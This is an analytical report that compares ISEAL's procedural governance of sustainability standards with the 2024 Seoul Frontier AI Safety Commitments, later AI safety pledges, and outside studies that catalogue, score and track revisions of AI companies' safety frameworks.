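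Industry's influence is harder to judge. With other factors held constant, its comments were less likely than others to change the text, except when they asked for weaker requirements. But 55% of comments from individual businesses approved of the existing wording and so called for no change, and van der Ven's statistical models do not separate these comments from the rest. The low success rate may therefore partly reflect that many businesses were already satisfied with the text.

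Small and medium-sized businesses did somewhat better than other commenters. About half of their successful comments asked for weaker requirements, and 2% asked for stronger ones. Some of the requests for weaker requirements may have been self-serving, while others may have come from small farms that could not keep up with the paperwork. Such businesses accounted for 0% of the comments in the Alliance for Water Stewardship's consultation, although the organisation's staff and stakeholders had stressed the value of an inclusive process.

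A single consultation, held by the Sustainable Agriculture Network in 2013, supplied 6,844 of the study's comments, or 86%, so the overall percentages mostly describe that consultation. The central pattern does not depend on it, because requests to weaken the standard were the type most likely to succeed at five of the six organisations, all except the Aquaculture Stewardship Council.

"Weaker" also needs care, because the researchers counted a request to drop a form the same way as a request to allow more pesticide, and some requirements probably deserved to go. The study also doesn't capture private lobbying, or what drafters tightened without being asked. Its narrower finding, that public comment periods seem more likely to preserve or soften a standard than to toughen it, is still awkward for ISEAL. An evaluator would have no reason to object to the softer text if the standard-setter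 had followed the required procedure.

### Criticisms and replies

**Members govern the body that judges them.** When Derkx studied ISEAL, representatives of its full members filled the board and had the final word on important decisions. A food brand's representative described ISEAL to Fransen as "a standard setters' interest group after all". ISEAL's main safeguard is that an outside evaluator decides whether a member complies. Derkx adds that the staff have considerable independence. They run the organisation day to day, develop most of its programmes and have helped newcomers that compete with existing members. ISEAL's suspension of the Sustainable Eel Group is evidence that it will act against a member. A dispute with one of the biggest labels would be a better test, because losing that label would hurt ISEAL much more.

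A related worry is who decides what counts as good practice. *Best practices in global governance* (2017), which uses ISEAL as its main case study, argues that a body issuing "best practices" draws its authority from what others already do. Somebody has to choose those practices, and although the term sounds technical, the choice can hide power and political aims. At ISEAL, established standard-setters had the first say over what newcomers would have to do. Others can object during public consultation on the code, subject to the limits that van der Ven found in consultations generally.

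**Following good procedures does not prove that a standard achieves good results.** Glasbergen and Schouten (2015), in *Transformative Capacities of Global Private Sustainability Standards*, point out that ISEAL does not address the content of its members' standards, so much of the confusion between them remains. Staying neutral on content made it easier for many organisations to join, but two founding members left, reportedly in part because ISEAL was reluctant to define sustainability clearly.

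Karin Kreider, writing as ISEAL's executive director, defended the emphasis on process by arguing that standards are more credible when businesses, NGOs, governments, producers and researchers all contribute their experience. This is a reasonable argument for consulting widely, since a rule written without farmers may be unworkable on a farm, but consultation does not guarantee that the rule will be strict. The ISEAL Code also requires members to study their own effects, which answers the criticism more directly. Glasbergen and Schouten themselves accept that rules on transparency and auditing could help exclude unreliable standards and strengthen the legitimacy of good ones.

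**The worst standard-setters can stay outside ISEAL.** Membership is voluntary, and an organisation that sells a meaningless label has little reason to join. Derkx found that meta-governance mostly improved schemes that were already among the best. The hope is that buyers will favour those schemes and put pressure on the rest.

How well this works depends on how much buyers care. Glasbergen and Schouten cite estimates from 2012 that certified products made up 9% of the coffee market, 13% of cocoa and 15% of palm oil. Even at those levels, supply exceeded demand, with an estimated 30% to 50% of certified production in surplus. Large markets such as China and India showed little interest, while Indonesia and Malaysia were developing their own palm oil standards. Dingwerth's *Field Recognition and the State Prerogative* (2017) adds that newer private standard-setters seem to rely less on presenting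 themselves as democratic. If so, approval from a body that promotes inclusive procedures may be worth less to them.

ISEAL's answer is to work with governments. Its *Governments and sustainability standards* argues, for example, that the Marine Stewardship Council, the Better Cotton Initiative and the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil all worked through governments to reach producers who might otherwise have been unable to get certified. This extends the better schemes to more producers, but it gives ISEAL no power over the organisations that ignore it.

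### What is known about results on the ground

None of these studies tests whether forests, fisheries or farms do better under Code Compliant schemes than under others, so they offer no direct evidence that ISEAL's codes improve results. Among Derkx's four cases, the only on-site measurements come from the handful of Turkish clothing factories, in a trial that ISEAL did not run.

The effect of ISEAL's code would be difficult to test. Even if researchers showed that the FSC's rules had made forests healthier, that would be weak evidence that ISEAL had contributed. To isolate the code's effect, researchers would have to follow the same schemes before and after complying with it, or compare them with similar schemes that never joined ISEAL. Similar schemes would be hard to find, because ISEAL's early members were already front-runners.

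Van der Ven notes that because so many factors affect the outcome, researchers and practitioners often treat a good process as a proxy for good results. For ISEAL this is close to circular, because its codes improve procedures and the improved procedures then count as a sign that the codes work. The evidence supports the more modest claim that ISEAL has changed how a number of standard-setters behave and how others regard them.

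### When ISEAL's method works

Even this more modest success depended on circumstances that other initiatives lacked. Most ISEAL members work in different sectors and do not compete with each other, so they could share experience and leave much of the work to a central staff without much suspicion. Where members did compete, ISEAL achieved less. Fransen describes talks that ISEAL held between Utz, Fairtrade and the Rainforest Alliance, all of which certify coffee. They agreed to stop criticising each other in public, to try joint training for auditors and to look further into overlapping requirements. They did not merge their audits, partly because Fairtrade used its own auditing organisation while the other two relied on outside firms.

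ISEAL also asked for changes that its members could accept. A forestry body can add a round of consultation without giving up its view of how to manage a forest. But procedure was the harder part for the clothing organisations, because each saw its way of checking factories as what made it distinctive. Derkx argues more broadly that organisations resist common rules most strongly on whatever they believe justifies their separate existence.

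An independent staff helped because the members already agreed on their general aims. The staff could write a technically good code faster than a committee of busy directors could. Derkx suggests that if the members had disagreed about the aims, they would have needed to do more of the work themselves, because people are more willing to carry out a compromise they helped to reach.

Members also had outside reasons to comply with ISEAL's codes. Fransen found that most full members depended on money from development agencies, which wanted evidence of results and less duplication. Governments and companies could use compliance with the codes to decide which labels to trust. Without these outside groups, a standard-setter would have gained little from the work of complying.

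Timing also mattered. The first tourism initiative tried to build an accreditation system before enough businesses wanted certification. But if an initiative starts too late, organisations will have become attached to their own systems and have more to lose from common rules.

Finally, the method works on organisations that want to improve, or at least to look credible. Derkx argues that improving the worst performers would require governments willing to compel them, or to hint that they might, while the private organisations keep a real part in writing the rules. At the time of that research, governments were still reluctant to try this.

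## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments got 16 AI companies to promise that each would publish a safety framework meeting some common requirements. The governments announced these promises, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, which they co-hosted six months after a meeting on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. They didn't compel any company to sign, so their method was closer to ISEAL's than to the government pressure that Derkx thought the worst performers would need.

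The original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. They were based in North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), by the law firm Freshfields, calls it particularly significant that both American and Chinese companies took part, because both countries have strong AI industries but regulate technology differently.

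### Three outcomes and eight commitments

The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy, has eight commitments under three outcomes.

**Outcome 1: companies identify, assess and manage risks effectively.**

- I. Assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- II. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and monitor how close each model is to them.
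- III. Explain how safeguards will keep risks within those thresholds.
- IV. Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold.
- V. Keep investing in the ability to do all of this.

**Outcome 2: companies are accountable.**

- VI. Adhere to the first five commitments, with assigned roles and enough resources.

**Outcome 3: companies are appropriately transparent to outsiders.**

- VII. Tell the public how the company is implementing the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Share more detail with trusted parties, such as the company's home government.
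- VIII. Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

Commitments II, III and IV set most of the requirements for a framework's contents. Suppose a developer considers it intolerable for a model to give untrained people a realistic chance of making a dangerous virus. Its framework must state this threshold, explain how the developer chose it and give specific examples of situations that would cross it. The framework must also describe the safeguards, which might include training the model to refuse requests for such help and securing its weights, the files needed to run a copy, and set out a procedure for when a model reaches the threshold. The developer may continue "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If no safeguard can achieve that, the developer commits "not to develop or deploy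 a model or system at all".

That last promise is stricter than anything in ISEAL's code, which never requires a standard-setter to leave a forest uncut.

A Seoul threshold is a level of risk, unlike a capability threshold, which is a level of ability. A model can have a dangerous ability and still pose a tolerable risk if its safeguards work. Companies may define their Seoul thresholds by ability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or where people use the model, as long as someone can assess whether a model has crossed them.

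The companies also affirmed existing good practices, which are separate from the framework. These include having testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and helping users recognise AI-generated sound and images.

### What each company decides for itself

The signatories did not agree on where the thresholds should lie, and Tech Monitor reported at the time that they had no common, precise definition. Under commitment II, companies should take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but each company makes the final choice. Two companies could therefore set very different thresholds for the same danger and both comply.

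Governments planned to narrow this gap. On the summit's second day, 27 countries and the EU agreed for the first time to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the British government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's digital secretary, said in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* that companies would set risk thresholds "beyond which they won't release" their models. If governments had agreed on common thresholds, the promise in commitment IV would have meant roughly the same thing at every company.

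The company also judges whether a model has crossed its threshold, because commitment IV uses the words "if they assess". The company should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". OpenAI's release of Astra in September 2026 fits this wording, because OpenAI assessed the remaining risk and found it acceptable. A company can comply with commitment VIII by stating that it does not involve outsiders.

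The commitments cover only frontier AI, which they define as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. A company whose models are less capable than its rivals' could argue that it has nothing to assess, although it did promise to publish a framework.

The Seoul text does not identify its drafters or mention a consultation. The British government published it as guidance, Computer Weekly reported that the two governments had "secured" the commitments, and AGORA lists the document as a private company's proposal. Officials and companies presumably negotiated the wording. The text has no counterpart to ISEAL's comment logs, so readers cannot tell whether a company asked for "if at all" or a government offered it.

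### Who published a framework

The companies had until the Paris AI summit in February 2025 to publish their frameworks. By then the organisers had lost interest in the subject. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, reports that the participating organisations presented company safety frameworks at events they had hastily organised in hotels around Paris, away from the venue. Speakers told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

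There was no official review of the promises, so outsiders checked them. The Midas Project, a campaign group, published a report on the 16 original signatories on 19 February. In its press release, carried in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the group said that most of them, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. The group used its own reading of the text, and its test was stricter than checking whether a framework existed.

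More companies had signed by 7 February 2025, according to the British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, put the total at 20. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework.

The eight include all three Chinese signatories: Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. Going by METR's list of published policies, the others were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute. Some of these companies may have thought their models were not advanced enough to need a framework, but the text they signed set a deadline and had no exemption for less advanced models.

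Seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed separate safety commitments under a state-backed domestic industry alliance in December 2024, pledging to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which added a promise to strengthen the assessment of misuse in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues also cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Unkept promises therefore extend beyond the Seoul commitments. They also extend beyond China, since five of the eight Seoul signatories without a framework are based elsewhere.

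The number of frameworks then stopped growing for a while. In March 2026 GovAI still counted 12 companies with frameworks, including Anthropic. Any later increase would be weaker evidence that the Seoul promise works, because Californian and European rules now also push large developers to publish frameworks.

The easiest commitment to check is whether a company has published its safety framework. Commitment IV matters only when a company's models approach a risk threshold and stopping would be expensive.

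### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitments, Anthropic promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. It dropped this promise on 24 February 2026, in the rewrite described earlier. It now only recommends the more demanding measures to the industry as a whole.

Anthropic's best-known reason was competition. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one of its executives told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its own announcement.

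Anthropic had expected that a model crossing a threshold would be a signal clear and strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, the tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic then supported a long trial in a real laboratory. The results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

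Anthropic also blamed governments' increased interest in competitiveness and growth, and the limited progress of federal safety legislation in the United States. Finally, it said that one company might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards planned for more capable models. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the future safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose.

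Another problem with the old policy, according to GovAI, was that it gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive measures or even a pause.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will wait until it is at least as safe as they are. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Neither promise would require it to stop in a close race between developers of mixed quality, the case that worries most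 people.

Critics objected on several grounds. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious. GovAI doubted that people would react as strongly to a report calling the risk unacceptable and explaining why the company was going ahead anyway. Zhang and colleagues quote METR's policy director, who feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually because no yes-or-no threshold forces a decision. Many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now weaken their own. GovAI also argued that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

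The blogger Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some had stopped believing any AI developer's safety commitments.

Anthropic's defenders could reply that the promise was never absolute. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, five months after signing the Seoul commitments, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Few people seem to have noticed this change. GovAI criticised Anthropic for letting others think the promise was firmer than it was, but came to view the new policy more favourably than it had at first. It thought admitting the constraints was better than keeping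 a promise Anthropic would not follow, and noted that existing protections stayed in place and that the company would now publish regular reports on overall risk.

Anthropic's complaint that it would fall behind if it stopped alone is a fair defence of its honesty, but it counts against the Seoul commitments. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all signed the same promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks. If every company had kept it, none would have fallen behind by doing so. But each company set its own thresholds and nobody verified the results, so none could count on the others to stop. Checking whether companies keep a promise like this catches those that break it and gives honest companies a reason to keep it.

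Whether Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments depends on how one reads them. The introduction lets a company's approach evolve as long as the company publicly explains why, and it describes all eight commitments as approaches to the three outcomes. On that reading, Anthropic could give up the promise to stop if it still managed its risks effectively and gave its reasons. It did give its reasons, at length. A stricter reading lets a company change its methods but not the promise itself. The text names no one to settle the question and has no complaints procedure. ISEAL, by contrast, suspended the Sustainable Eel Group within two weeks of a complaint.

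### Later pledges

Several new pledges followed in the autumn of 2026, each with a different set of companies.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. According to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), President Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The four-point plan focuses on independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Both Duball's headline and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* use the phrase "morally binding", which seems to mean that the companies have no legal duty to comply. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier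 AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the plan as a path towards self-regulation but thought that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Unlike the Seoul commitments, this one includes dates for setting up checks. The White House's AI task force and the companies agreed on four deadlines, as LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The companies are to have internal safety teams and partnerships with third-party evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027. In early December, none of the deadlines had arrived, and nobody outside the task force and the companies knew what would happen to a company that missed one. Much will depend on who appoints the committees and whether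 they publish their findings.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Macron. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the official French version, names the Seoul commitments among the work it builds on. The first signatories, listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), were six governments, four civil society organisations and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Sakana AI. The declaration stayed open for others to join. The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI.

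The Paris Call goes further than Seoul in some respects. Its signatories promise to build a common framework, with shared technical standards, for evaluating models and managing their risks. They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format so that readers can compare them. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and companies and governments will also work on sharing information about serious incidents. The main weakness of the Seoul text is that it let each company define its own thresholds. A common framework would address this, but the Paris Call sets no deadline for finishing one.

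The section on checks is less clear. All signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent evaluation. This could be demanding, but only in a country that has such standards. The paragraph addressed to developers is weaker, committing them to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer could probably satisfy this by continuing its current practices.

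The Paris Call also omits the promise to withhold a model whose risks are intolerable. Developers instead promise mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. These mechanisms are useful, but they do not commit a company to stopping at any particular point.

In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) noted that the declaration set no shared risk limits and reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought it was too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two and a half years after 27 countries agreed in Seoul to develop common thresholds, the nine governments on the longer Paris list had still not put any into a joint text.

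Early in December, developers including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles III called in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that organises conferences, drafted them. The ten principles include keeping humans in control of AI and making it "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles are binding, and reported no arrangement for checking whether signatories follow them.

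Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House and Paris texts. A developer that wants to cooperate now has several overlapping sets of commitments to keep, much as coffee standard-setters had to satisfy several bodies. A reluctant developer can choose the set that suits it best.

### Were the commitments worth having?

The main argument for the commitments is that they made it normal to publish a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit. Nine more signatories published theirs in the following year and a half, including companies that had shown little sign of doing so on their own. Some would probably have published anyway, since customers and governments were starting to ask. But a public promise with a deadline made it more awkward not to publish, and it allowed a small group like the Midas Project to compare what companies had said with what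 they had done.

The frameworks then gave lawmakers a starting point. Anthropic counts this among the successes of its policy, and the Seoul commitments probably helped by showing that companies from several continents could accept the same outline. When critics complained that the commitments were not binding, Freshfields pointed out that voluntary promises have often given lawmakers a starting point for new technologies.

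The argument against the commitments is that companies got credit for signing whether or not they followed through. Eight of the 20 signatories had still not published a framework ten months after the deadline, and the commitments set no penalty for this. The other 12 chose their own limits and judged their own models, and one of the most safety-minded later found the central promise too burdensome to keep if other companies did not do the same. The commitments also had the least effect on the companies that most needed them, because a signatory that ignored them lost little more than a company that never signed.

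The British government's page for the commitments shows no update after 7 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit opened, so it does not record which companies met the deadline. ISEAL's public directory shows which members have passed an evaluation and which have only joined. The two host governments could easily have published a similar list for the Seoul signatories by checking 20 websites, without a new law or an inspector.

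## Outside comparisons of company frameworks

METR's *Common Elements* lists which of nine elements each of the twelve published frameworks contains, and is the closest thing to a public record of how the Seoul signatories did. Other researchers have scored the same documents or traced how they change between versions. These comparisons are more independent than anything in the Seoul process, but no company has promised to meet their criteria.

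### Nine common elements

The counts below come from the December 2025 edition, which was still METR's latest in June 2026.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
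| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full capability testing | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Full capability testing means trying to bring out everything a model can do, because a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

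All twelve companies describe safeguards, some form of oversight and a way of updating the framework, but fewer commit to anything that could stop a project. Every framework studied in METR's first edition, from August 2024, used capability thresholds. By December 2025 more companies had frameworks, but the frameworks had less in common, since METR was also counting Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, whose frameworks have no capability thresholds.

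The counts also show how many signatories wrote into their frameworks the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks. A framework fully matches this promise only if it has conditions for halting both development and deployment. Six of the 20 signatories have both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Another five have one of the two, with Amazon, Naver and xAI covering only deployment, and Magic and NVIDIA only development, which brings the number with at least one to 11. Cohere's framework has neither, and the other eight signatories had no framework.

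METR recorded whether an element was present, not how strong it was. Cohere's safeguards, for example, deal with malware, insecure code and unlawful discrimination, so they count towards the twelve without addressing biological weapons. Thresholds for the same danger can also differ. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, so a new Meta model might not cross them if a rival's model already offered the same help. That model could still cross OpenAI's threshold.

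The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, and the UK AI Security Institute, in its *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, have produced similar catalogues. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) groups both with METR's as work that describes frameworks without scoring them. Citing one of the Forum's briefs, it lists the usual contents as risk assessment, thresholds, safeguards, pause commitments and governance, which is close to METR's list. In a later brief, the Forum warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. The problem is real, and Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pause commitment, but the Forum represents companies that would have to comply with the thresholds.

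### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues work with SaferAI, a French non-profit, and they scored the twelve frameworks that METR had catalogued. Their yardstick was a set of 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts:

- **Risk identification:** how the company finds out what could go wrong.
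- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it accepts, and which measurements would show that it has reached the limit.
- **Risk treatment:** what safeguards it uses and how it checks that they work.
- **Risk governance:** who decides, who can object and who audits.

Each criterion has a checklist. For one, the scorers checked whether the company had stated the most risk it would accept in each area, which it could express as a number of deaths for biological weapons or as economic damage for cyberattacks. They chose from seven marks, from 0% for no mention to 100%. A company that wrote "we may consider" got a lower mark than one that wrote "we will". One researcher first scored three of the parts and another scored governance, then two more checked all 780 marks for consistency. SaferAI published the reasoning behind every mark, with quotations, so companies can check the evidence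 for any mark they dispute.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Amazon and Microsoft each scored 18%, NVIDIA and xAI 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

The six frameworks that contain all nine of METR's elements scored between 18% and 34%, so a framework can include an element and still fall far short of SaferAI's criteria for it. For example, METR found accountability in all twelve frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies 0% for internal audit and eight 0% for having an executive in charge of risk. No company promised to let outside testers write up their findings without interference.

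The halting rules also look weaker under this method. Most companies keep discretion over whether to pause, and their executives usually have the final say. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because an outsider cannot tell from words like "severe" and "acceptable" when the company has gone too far. Among safeguards, those against loss of control scored lowest, with a median of 6%. Companies mostly described research they planned to do, which may be honest, since nobody yet knows how to solve the problem.

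Anthropic's score of 34% measures its promises against criteria that Stelling and colleagues describe as aspirational, not the share of its risk that it controls. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also did not judge how good the promises were, so a company could set its thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model and still earn a high mark for having thresholds.

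The scores also don't measure whether a company does what it has written. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Conversely, a company with careful internal procedures but a vague framework will score badly. Scoring written frameworks rather than practice probably explains some of the disagreement between raters. SaferAI put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta made firmer written commitments. AI Lab Watch, a project that judges a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

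### Where the 54% comes from

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the highest mark that any of the twelve companies received on each of the 65 criteria. With the usual weights, the peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median score.

Suppose there were only two companies and two equally weighted criteria, audits and thresholds. The first company gets 90% for audits and 10% for thresholds, an average of 50%. The second gets 10% and 50%, an average of 30%. The peer ceiling is the average of the best mark on each criterion, 90% and 50%, or 70%. Neither company reaches it, but each could by copying the other on the criterion where the other scores higher.

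| Part | Median | Best single company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The four parts count equally, so the overall figure is the average of the last column. Governance has by far the highest ceiling. OpenAI's internal advisory group and G42's promise of annual external audits each scored 90%, on different criteria, and NVIDIA scored 75%, partly for building risk awareness into its engineers' daily work. Banks and airlines have had such arrangements for decades, so developers mostly need to adopt them. The ceiling for risk analysis is only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest good methods for it may not exist yet.

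The peer ceiling helps answer a company that calls stricter commitments impossible, because some company in the industry has already put each of them in writing. It doesn't show that any company could carry them all out together. The best mark on 16 of the 65 criteria went to companies outside the group that Stelling and colleagues consider the frontier (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI). A company with less capable models may find it easier to make an ambitious promise, because it is less likely to have to act on it. The ceiling is also probably a little high, because taking the highest of twelve marks tends to select marks on which the scorers were too generous.

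SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, which Stelling and colleagues disclose, because it helped G42 write its framework. G42 came third overall, and some of its marks raise the ceiling. For example, it got 90% for having a management committee on AI risk, while no other company got more than 25%. In such cases, SaferAI's evidence that the industry can do better comes from a document SaferAI helped draft. I don't think this matters much, since G42 still scored only 24%, but SaferAI could easily have arranged for an outsider to score that one framework.

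### How frameworks change between versions

Scores like these go out of date quickly. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI have all replaced the versions that SaferAI scored. Stelling and colleagues noticed two companies loosening their wording during the study. xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" share material with outside testers. Google DeepMind removed the example figure of "2x" from a threshold defined as a substantial acceleration in AI progress compared with the rate from 2020 to 2024.

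Zhu (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, quantified this kind of observation in *Silent Revision*. Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve companies' frameworks, including files that a company had replaced without changing the version label. Seven companies had published at least two labelled versions. From their frameworks, Zhu chose 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

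A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how strongly it binds the company, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Changing "will" to "may" is material, while rewording a sentence with the same force is not. Zhu then compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, and sorted it into one of three groups:

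- **Announced:** a reader of the account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.
- **Partly announced:** the account mentions the commitment, or the type of commitment, but not what happened to it.
- **Silent:** the account does not identify the change at all.

This gives two versions of what Zhu calls the silent revision rate:

Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

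Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Suppose a company changes ten commitments. Its changelog clearly describes four of the changes, for example that the company will now run a certain test every six months instead of every three. It describes another three only as "updated reporting procedures", although the company will publish less. It leaves out the last three. The strict rate is 60% (six changes), and the lenient rate is 30% (three changes).

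The real figures were close to these. Companies had not clearly announced 64% of their material changes, and had not announced 30% at all. Microsoft had the highest strict rate, at 86%. It changed its promise to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve. In the changelog, Microsoft described this as "adjusting the update cadence" and did not mention that the reviews would become less frequent.

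Some of the silent changes concerned the promise to pause. In the second version of its framework, from October 2024, Anthropic replaced this promise with a commitment to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and allowed temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account, which may help explain why so few people noticed it before 2026. Meta, by contrast, recorded in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

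A company can also change its framework without changing the version number. Version 1.1 of Meta's framework originally covered models that "match or exceed" the most capable ones. Meta later replaced the file with one that omitted "match or" but was still labelled version 1.1. The framework then no longer covered a model that only equalled the best, and two people citing version 1.1 could be citing different rules.

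Longer explanations did not seem to help much. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 rewrite ran to more than 14,000 words but did not clearly announce 58 of the 86 material changes. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to leave a smaller share of changes without a clear announcement, although eight pairs are too few to be sure. The most complete form of account is a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for the February 2026 rewrite, its largest. In one redlined revision that Zhu traced, the redline showed all five material changes, while the changelog and version history left two unclear.

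### How far to trust the revision figures

Zhu found that 75% of traced changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document, and this is likely to be the paper's most quoted finding. The figure compares 230 such changes with 76 that strengthened a commitment. It leaves out 173 commitments that were new in the later version, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. With those included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Companies seem to loosen existing commitments more often than they tighten them, but they also add new ones, and a count cannot show whether the additions make up for the losses. Zhu also counted changes that were partly stronger and partly weaker as weakenings. Without them, the 75% falls to 70%.

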